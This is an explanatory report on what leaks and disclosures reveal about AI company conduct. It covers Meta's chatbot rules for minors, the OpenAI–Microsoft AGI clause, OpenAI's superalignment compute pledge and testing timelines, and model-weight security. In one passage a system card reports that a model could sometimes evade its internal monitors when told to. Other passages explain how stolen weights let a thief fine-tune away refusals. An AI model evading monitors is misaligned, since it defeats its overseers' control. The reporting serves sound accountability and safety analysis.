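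But the judge did act on them. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that Meta must prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and must stop adults from prompting chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial arguing that teenagers evade its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended.

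Torrez counted the limits on chatbots among the most important parts of the ruling, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Their practical effect is uncertain. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the limits apply only in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and that the company has said it will appeal. Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

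On 26 August, Meta settled a separate case with more than 50 other attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the main terms, including daily time limits, a block on overnight use and a ban on misleading statements about safety features. None of the listed terms concerns chatbots. Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped for a national version of New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors (*Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

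The settlement will also produce new evidence about Meta's conduct that the public may never see. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to the states. But in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute says the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

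State officials have since turned to chatbots more directly. Torrez had begun drafting legislation on chatbots and child safety by August. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reported that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

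### Why Meta's safety framework was not at issue

Meta already had a safety framework when the standards leaked. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. It did not cover chatbots flirting with children, so Meta could approve a rule allowing this without violating the framework. Meta may have been violating the framework in other ways, but the passages Reuters quoted do not show whether it tested its models for dangerous abilities or what it did with the results.

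The approvals give some indirect reason for concern, because a safety framework also relies on internal review. Lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist all signed off on rules that Meta disowned as soon as a reporter asked about them. But the people who assess whether a model could help build a weapon may be different and more careful, and they answer a narrower question than the reviewers of a 200-page rulebook. The New Mexico tests measured how often chatbots broke Meta's content policies, and those results don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

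## OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and the definition of AGI

Since 2018, OpenAI has promised that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, will benefit all of humanity. It later said publicly that Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, would have no commercial rights to such a system. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a different test for AGI, tied to about $100 billion in profits. Contract leaks like this let outsiders compare a company's public promises with the terms it has signed.

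### What OpenAI had told the public

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). By 2023, OpenAI's web page on its corporate structure stated that the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company would determine when it had attained AGI. Neither Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (its models, code and methods) nor its other commercial terms would cover such a system (CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*).

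OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a commitment specific enough for OpenAI to break, because it set out who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, how AGI was defined and which rights Microsoft would not have. The New York Times, citing 19 anonymous sources, reported in October 2024 that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once the company reached AGI. According to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, the clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. OpenAI had already published the exclusion, but not the contract's definition of AGI.

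### The private definition

In December 2024, The Information reported on leaked documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. They described OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, which was still undisclosed. According to the documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Those profits were limited because OpenAI was then a "capped-profit company", as OpenAI (2023) put it when announcing Microsoft's new investment. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the familiar definition rather than a replacement. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

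The Information published more details in June 2025, which The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarises. The companies had added a clause on "Sufficient AGI" when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's board would decide whether its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits, which for Microsoft alone came to $92 billion at the time. OpenAI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding this. The Decoder mentions no document behind these details, so they are best treated as a source account.

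A lawsuit later confirmed parts of both stories. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company and Microsoft for allegedly betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The 2019 contract became a public exhibit at the trial in spring 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter. The contract therefore matched the public promise at first, and the two differed from 2023.

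*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also supports the $92 billion figure, reporting that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave it as the company's target return. The $100 billion figure is harder to reconcile with testimony from David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion under the 2023 agreement to pay all its investors their target returns. Both totals could be right if "earliest investors" meant only some of those investors.

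The memo also showed that Microsoft's target would grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four 20% increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the test for Sufficient AGI followed that figure, as the June report implies, the test became harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to what the technology could do.

### How the definition changed the promise

Suppose OpenAI built a system that did most jobs better than people, but cheap rival systems kept prices too low for it ever to earn investors $100 billion. The system would be AGI by the charter's definition, so Microsoft should have no commercial rights to it. But it would not count as AGI under the private test, so Microsoft would keep its licence.

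OpenAI could reach that result without contradicting the wording on its website. The page left the decision to the board, but did not specify what evidence the board would need or whether anyone else had a say. The board could argue that a system unable to earn so much had not yet outperformed people at "most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence would still exclude AGI, but fewer systems would count as AGI, and Microsoft could block the method for deciding which ones did. Readers of the website would expect Microsoft's rights to end when the technology became too powerful for one company to control, but under the private test they would end when the technology could earn enough to pay investors in full.

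There is a reasonable defence of the private test. Willison points out that companies whose agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived need a more concrete definition than the charter's. OpenAI could also gain from declaring AGI early, since it would escape its obligations to Microsoft, so an investor putting in $10 billion would want a measurable threshold and some control over how OpenAI measured it. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the public only the simpler definition.

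Two accounts suggest that the 2023 agreement may have contradicted even the wording of the promise. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would receive any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's website was misleading about who would have access to AGI. However, The Information reported in June 2025 that OpenAI could still move to cut off Microsoft's access if its board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. The accounts don't prove a breach, because one comes from an unnamed person, the other comes from an opposing lawyer, and neither quotes the clause.

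### The dispute in 2025

The clause became contentious when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business. The Irish Times' *OpenAI negotiates with Microsoft to unlock new funding and future IPO* (2025) reported in May, citing several people with knowledge of the talks, that the companies were rewriting their partnership. A central issue was how much of the restructured company Microsoft would get for the more than $13 billion it had invested.

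Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Microsoft's executives had accepted the clause in 2019 with few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. By 2025, Altman was suggesting that AGI was within sight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed this as "AGI hype" and argued that the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. In public, the companies said only that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic about their partnership.

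The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. The companies indirectly confirmed such a restriction in October, when they announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI".

### What the companies then published

The new agreement of 28 October 2025 gave Microsoft roughly 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth about $135 billion. According to OpenAI's summary of the terms (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

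OpenAI had openly reversed its promise to keep AGI outside Microsoft's licence. Since the announcement treated a declaration of AGI as a future event, Microsoft had not yet received anything that OpenAI called AGI. OpenAI had therefore revised the promise rather than breached it, but anyone who had relied on the exclusion could no longer do so. OpenAI's *Our structure*, the current version of the page that once contained the promise, no longer mentions it.

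The companies still did not publish the test for AGI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that they had given no details of the panel's composition, which also left its criteria unclear. In February 2026, the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", again without publishing it.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Verge took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

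| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | Test | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's website, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Licences and commercial terms exclude AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as leaked (The Decoder) | The board, by a method Microsoft approves | Ability to generate investors' maximum profits | Exclusive rights end |
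| October 2025 (OpenAI) | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Unpublished | Exclusive rights, revenue share and access to research methods end; rights to models and products continue |
| April 2026 (OpenAI) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None mentioned |

Under the October agreement, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, was to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI did not mention the panel or this access in the April announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether reaching AGI would still end the access.

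### Leaked payments

In November 2025, the blogger Ed Zitron published figures on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, taken from documents he had viewed. OpenAI paid $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft*. Under the October terms, these payments would stop once the panel verified AGI, so their size indicates how much OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI.

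The leaked documents make it easy to underestimate OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI reportedly gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so a payment of $493.8 million implies revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2024. But OpenAI had expected sales of about $3.7 billion that year, according to a New York Times report cited in Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. A source gave TechCrunch a likely explanation. Microsoft also owed OpenAI royalties from Bing and from selling access to OpenAI's models, and it deducted these before recording the payments. The leaked figures were therefore net amounts, which is consistent with Zitron presenting his estimates as minimums.

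The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the figures. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) says Microsoft later reported $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI for the year to June 2026. That total includes other income as well as the revenue share, so readers cannot use it to check the leaked payments.

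The companies did not disclose the size of the cap they agreed to in April. Muppidi and Holmes reported in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* that OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion without the cap. If the $97 billion saving and the $135 billion total cover the same payments, the cap is about $38 billion.

### Why contracts leak

A leaked contract is hard to trace because, as with OpenAI's exit papers, there are many copies. Each party keeps one, lawyers draft and review it, and investors want to know which terms affect their returns. OpenAI itself had given investors the documents behind the $100 billion story. A contract's terms also stay in force for years, so an old document can still be news.

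Business reporters look for such documents because their readers have money at stake, so a promise about AGI gets more attention when billions of dollars depend on it. Insiders also have more reason to talk during negotiations, since either side may hope to gain from publicity. Much of the reporting on the AGI clause appeared between May and July 2025, when the companies were renegotiating. Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists* (2025) also relied on sources for its account of the tensions. People who talk during a negotiation may exaggerate their own side's strength, so their accounts deserve more caution than a contract's text.

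Lawsuits can also make contracts public. In January 2026, GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them newly public through Musk's lawsuit. The documents included private emails and messages about the partnership, which a leaked contract would not contain.

### Decisions outside the contract

A contract sets out who can make a decision, but it cannot show how they made it. Even the full agreement might not show whether OpenAI's board had ever assessed a model against the AGI test, what evidence it saw or whether anyone objected. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models could not explain how the company came to test an early GPT-4 model in India. A leaked contract might define the "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025 without showing whether Microsoft had put them in place.

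Trial testimony showed that Microsoft had influenced, outside the written terms of the contract, who would sit on the board that could end its exclusive rights. The 2023 agreement left the decision on Sufficient AGI to OpenAI's board. That November, the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then resigned. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some of the proposed new directors and approved others. He said he had mostly suggested general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's nonprofit, testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one.

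## Computing power and testing time for safety work at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. That month it also joined other companies in promising the White House that they would test their models before release. Insiders later told reporters that OpenAI had given the research far too little computing power and rushed the tests. These stories relied only on sources' accounts, unlike those about OpenAI's exit papers.

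### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that had four years to solve "superintelligence alignment", the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then scale up its work, which would require vast amounts of computing power (usually called compute).

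OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It did not say how much was due in any one year, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It was also unclear who would get the compute. The announcement's opening lines linked it to the new team, but further down OpenAI dedicated it to the problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

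The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. On 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune story *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* that the company had never delivered the compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work had spoken to him anonymously, some fearing for their jobs and some for their vested equity. OpenAI's exit papers, which Vox published the next day, help explain these fears.

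According to these sources, the team got its compute from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and its share was far below 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

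All the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence, but one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that person is right, OpenAI was falling short soon after making the pledge, and the boardroom dispute can't explain the shortage.

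A few days before the story appeared, Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His post supports the claim of a shortage but gives no figure.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a figure in a New Yorker article on Altman in April 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's compute at between 1% and 2%, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of it was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, a senior executive admitted that OpenAI was not keeping the pledge as Leike understood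 it.

### OpenAI's version of the pledge

In July 2024, five US senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage would be (US Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, as NDTV reported, but it did not say how much it had used so far. Altman then posted that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

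The previous July, OpenAI had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Altman was right that the pledge had never been for one team alone, but he widened it by counting those existing efforts towards the 20%. His post also left out the words "secured to date", so readers could easily think he meant a fifth of everything OpenAI had in 2024.

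### How the same usage can pass or fail

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

Suppose a company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its stock then doubled every year, to 200,000 in the second year, 400,000 in the third and 800,000 in the fourth. Its research on superintelligence alignment uses 5,000 chips throughout the four years. Its other safety work, such as testing current models, uses another 15,000. One chip running for one year provides one "chip-year", so the alignment research uses 20,000 chip-years.

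| Meaning of the pledge | Amount due | Alignment research alone (5,000 chips) | All safety work (20,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 stock in every year | 20,000 chips each year | Fails from the first year | Passes |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock in every year | 5,000 chips each year | Passes | Passes |
| The same total, at any time before July 2027 | 20,000 chip-years | Passes, but only at the deadline | Passes after one year |
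| 20% of the whole stock as it grows | 20,000 chips, rising to 160,000 | Fails from the first year | Passes in the first year, then fails |

The first row is the most natural reading, because a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years would normally set them aside at the start. But a company that wanted to defend itself could choose the third row, which would let it give the research nothing for three years, provide 20,000 chips in the fourth and still say it had kept its word. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show a breach under this reading.

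The New Yorker's figure doesn't settle the matter either. If the 1% to 2% was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, the team did not get even the 5% a year in the second row. But if it was a share of a total that had since grown fivefold, 1% of the new total would equal 5% of the old one, and the team would have received that 5%. Fortune's sources used the July 2023 stock for comparison but gave no number. Old chips also do less work than new ones, so a team given old chips could have a larger share of the chips than of the compute.

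Only OpenAI's internal records could settle whether the company gave alignment research the share of computing power it promised. An outsider would need an inventory of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, logs of how much each project had used since then, and the rule for deciding which projects counted as alignment research. Any one of these would be of little use alone. The logs, for example, would show how much the team used but not what share of the total that was. None of these records has leaked.

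Even so, the accounts are strong evidence that OpenAI did not keep the promise in its natural sense. Two groups of journalists, almost two years apart, found several people who described the same shortage, and Leike confirmed part of it under his own name. OpenAI could have rebutted them by giving one percentage, which the senators had asked for. But the promise was worded so loosely that the leaks could not prove OpenAI broke it.

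After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's approach to safety in a post. Kahn read it as putting much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. Two months later, insiders began to complain about the testing too.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024. It was the company's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework for safety, published the previous December. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry the new tests to meet the launch date the company's leaders had set. The story, which the Sun Journal republished, cited three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

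The testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week, although employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

OpenAI confirmed much of this. A representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke to the newspaper anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The schedule is one of the better-established facts in any source account about OpenAI, because both sides gave the same length of time and disagreed only about whether it was enough.

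The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. The team had practised the tests beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model was, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the representative had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result therefore did not have to delay the launch, which should have made it easier for testers to report one.

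Even with the fallback plan, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, also had little time, and the team had to warn the group of this in advance. Reviewers with a day or two to read the results may miss a weakness in the tests, even if the testers finished all of them.

Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post's sources did not describe a dangerous result. Many staff were dismayed because OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The White House commitment set no minimum length for tests, so a rushed test did not break it.

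A skipped review is much easier to judge than a short one, because nobody has to assess a test to see that something went wrong. The New Yorker described a case from before the 2023 promises, in which Microsoft released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley learned of this from an employee after a meeting, although Altman had briefed the board for many hours.

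### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. Outside testers are useful sources on testing time because they know when they received a model and when their findings were due.

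Testers had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days to test OpenAI's upcoming o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said the company wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one current tester called the change "reckless" and argued that more capable models required more caution.

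OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is partly fair, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test is. But automation helps much less when a specialist has to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, or when testers need time to think of new attacks.

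The Financial Times also reported two problems with the methods, which matter more than the number of days. The first is that OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised data. Testers can fine-tune a model on biology, for instance, to find out how dangerous it could become in skilled hands, and without this step they may underestimate what it can do. Readers could partly check the claim, because OpenAI's published safety report on a newer model, o3-mini, mentioned a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models.

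The second problem was that testers often received a "checkpoint", a version saved before development had finished, instead of the model OpenAI eventually released. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the remaining differences affected safety.

Like the Post, the Financial Times had evidence about how OpenAI tested its models but none that a model had failed. The absence of bad results is less reassuring, however, because OpenAI had not run the fine-tuning tests and so had no results from them to hide.

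### Testing in late 2026

Neither story is a guide to OpenAI's current practice. Four days after the Financial Times report, the company published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for reducing risks and clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and discloses the results. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

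There is now more public evidence about testing time, some of it from the testers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent their final report on 13 November. They had 18 days, far less than the six months for GPT-4. But GPT-6.2 Astra was an update to a model that OpenAI had released in September, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in its biological abilities.

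SecureBio's findings are a better sign of whether testers had enough time than the number of days. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to look for dangerous content. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion, whereas earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio therefore had access early enough for its findings to change the product. This was one organisation testing one kind of risk, so it does not show that every tester had enough time.

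OpenAI has also delayed a release because of its own tests. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra showed such strong hacking skills in evaluations that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level in its framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed this the day after the company reached that conclusion, and announced a pause in any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the release out of concern that hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. The company released the model on 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards.

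The public learned of this uncomfortable result without a leak, but OpenAI might not disclose every such result. A company can present a dangerous ability as a sign of technical progress, but it has less to gain from announcing that it released a model whose safeguards had failed.

### Why a leaked test result may prove little

A testing schedule is easy to understand because anyone can compare a week with six months, and a tester can remember the dates without taking a document. Evaluation results are much harder to leak in a useful form. If a reporter obtained a page showing that an OpenAI model had refused only 10% of dangerous biology requests, that number alone would not be enough to show that the company had released an unsafe model.

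The reporter would first have to know which version the testers had used. In SecureBio's assessment, an early variant without classifiers seldom refused the test requests, while the updated variant and every variant with the released product's full safeguards refused all of them. A leaker who passed on only the first result would have shared a genuine document but misled readers about what the public could use.

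The testing method matters just as much. A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Tests can also go wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test, according to the card's log of corrections. If someone had leaked the original scores, they would have been wrong. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its tests, graders and policies over time. Two leaked results from different months could therefore suggest a decline in safety that never happened.

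Interpreting a score also requires a threshold, but OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a model can do to real systems, and no single percentage corresponds to that. In August 2026, the company used expert assessments as well as test results to decide that it could not rule out the level. A leaked score without those assessments would not show whether the framework required OpenAI to do anything.

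Finally, a reporter would need an expert to interpret the result, and the expert would need details that the leaker might not have. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so a high error rate is as easy to misread as Meta's 67% figure from the New Mexico court.

A leak could prove that a company hid a failed test only if it included all of this and also showed that the company knew the result before release and left it out of its published account. No leak about OpenAI's testing has done this. The insiders who spoke to The Washington Post and the Financial Times gave good reasons to think that OpenAI might miss a danger, which is a serious criticism but different from an accusation that it concealed a danger it had found.

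Leaks also have to add to what developers already publish, and developers now publish a lot. Few insiders could leak anything as detailed as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card. It reports several unfavourable results, including that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to. It also includes alignment findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models.

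OpenAI selects most of the tests in its system cards, describes the methods and chooses which comparisons to show. The o3-mini report accurately described GPT-4o's fine-tuning result, but a reader could have missed that there was none for o3-mini itself. OpenAI has less control over what the public learns when testers such as SecureBio publish their own reports, although it still decides which versions of a model they receive and when.

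## What leaks have shown about the security of model weights

AI developers promise to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, with stronger protection as the models become more dangerous. Between 2023 and 2026, a hacker stole staff discussions from OpenAI, and the company ignored years of internal warnings, according to insiders. In the same period, Anthropic left unpublished drafts open to the public and let strangers access a restricted model. These cases all involved the people and systems around the weights. None showed that anyone had copied the weights, or how well the promised controls worked.

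### What developers promise, and why proof is scarce

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring and filters. The thief can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Most of the other safeguards in a safety framework therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

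Wang and colleagues found three promises in companies' commitments to the White House on proprietary and unreleased weights. The companies would apply cybersecurity measures to the weights, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff who needed it. Safety frameworks also tie the level of security to a model's risk, and developers often describe that level by the attackers it should stop. An ordinary criminal is much easier to keep out than a disloyal engineer who already has an account, or a foreign intelligence service that can spend years on the attempt.

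OpenAI acted on such a promise in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders cannot check whether its stricter security controls were strong enough for a model so skilled at hacking.

Developers have a good reason to say little about their security, because a detailed account of their defences would help attackers, but a developer with poor security can give the same reason.

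Theft of weights is also hard to notice, because copying them leaves the original in place. The developer may never find out, and a spy agency with a copy would have nothing to gain by announcing it. A lack of reported thefts is therefore consistent with either excellent security or an undetected theft.

Insiders who know of a serious weakness have reason to withhold the details, because a document showing that a control on the weights had failed could help thieves. The employees who worry most about theft may therefore be the least willing to give such a document to a reporter. They are more likely to describe the problem in general terms, as OpenAI's staff have done.

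### The intrusion OpenAI did not announce

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), cites two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

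OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public or the FBI because, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and the company saw no threat to national security. It believed the hacker was one person with no known link to a foreign government.

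OpenAI signed the White House commitments three months after that meeting, so the earlier intrusion did not violate them. But people who read the commitments in July 2023 did not know that a hacker had recently been inside one of the company's systems, so they could not ask what OpenAI had changed since.

A rival who learned from the stolen discussions how OpenAI designs its models could avoid some expensive mistakes but would still have to train a model, whereas a thief with the weights would have the finished product. The intrusion shows that OpenAI failed to protect some of its technical secrets. The story's only information about the weights is an assurance that the hacker did not reach the systems that held the AI, which outsiders cannot confirm.

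The incident also led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, to send the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024).

The same Fortune story describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which stored users' conversations unencrypted. An engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed this out publicly on 2 July 2024, and OpenAI fixed it. He did not need a leak, because anyone could install the app and examine what it stored. OpenAI's weights are held on systems inside the company, so the public depends on insiders or OpenAI itself to learn of a flaw there.

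### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been complaining about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relied on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had taken their concerns to top executives and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

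The main complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This was possible because the company kept most of its code in one shared store, known as a monorepo. Shared stores are common at technology companies because they make it easy for engineers to reuse each other's work. The size and complexity of OpenAI's may once have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

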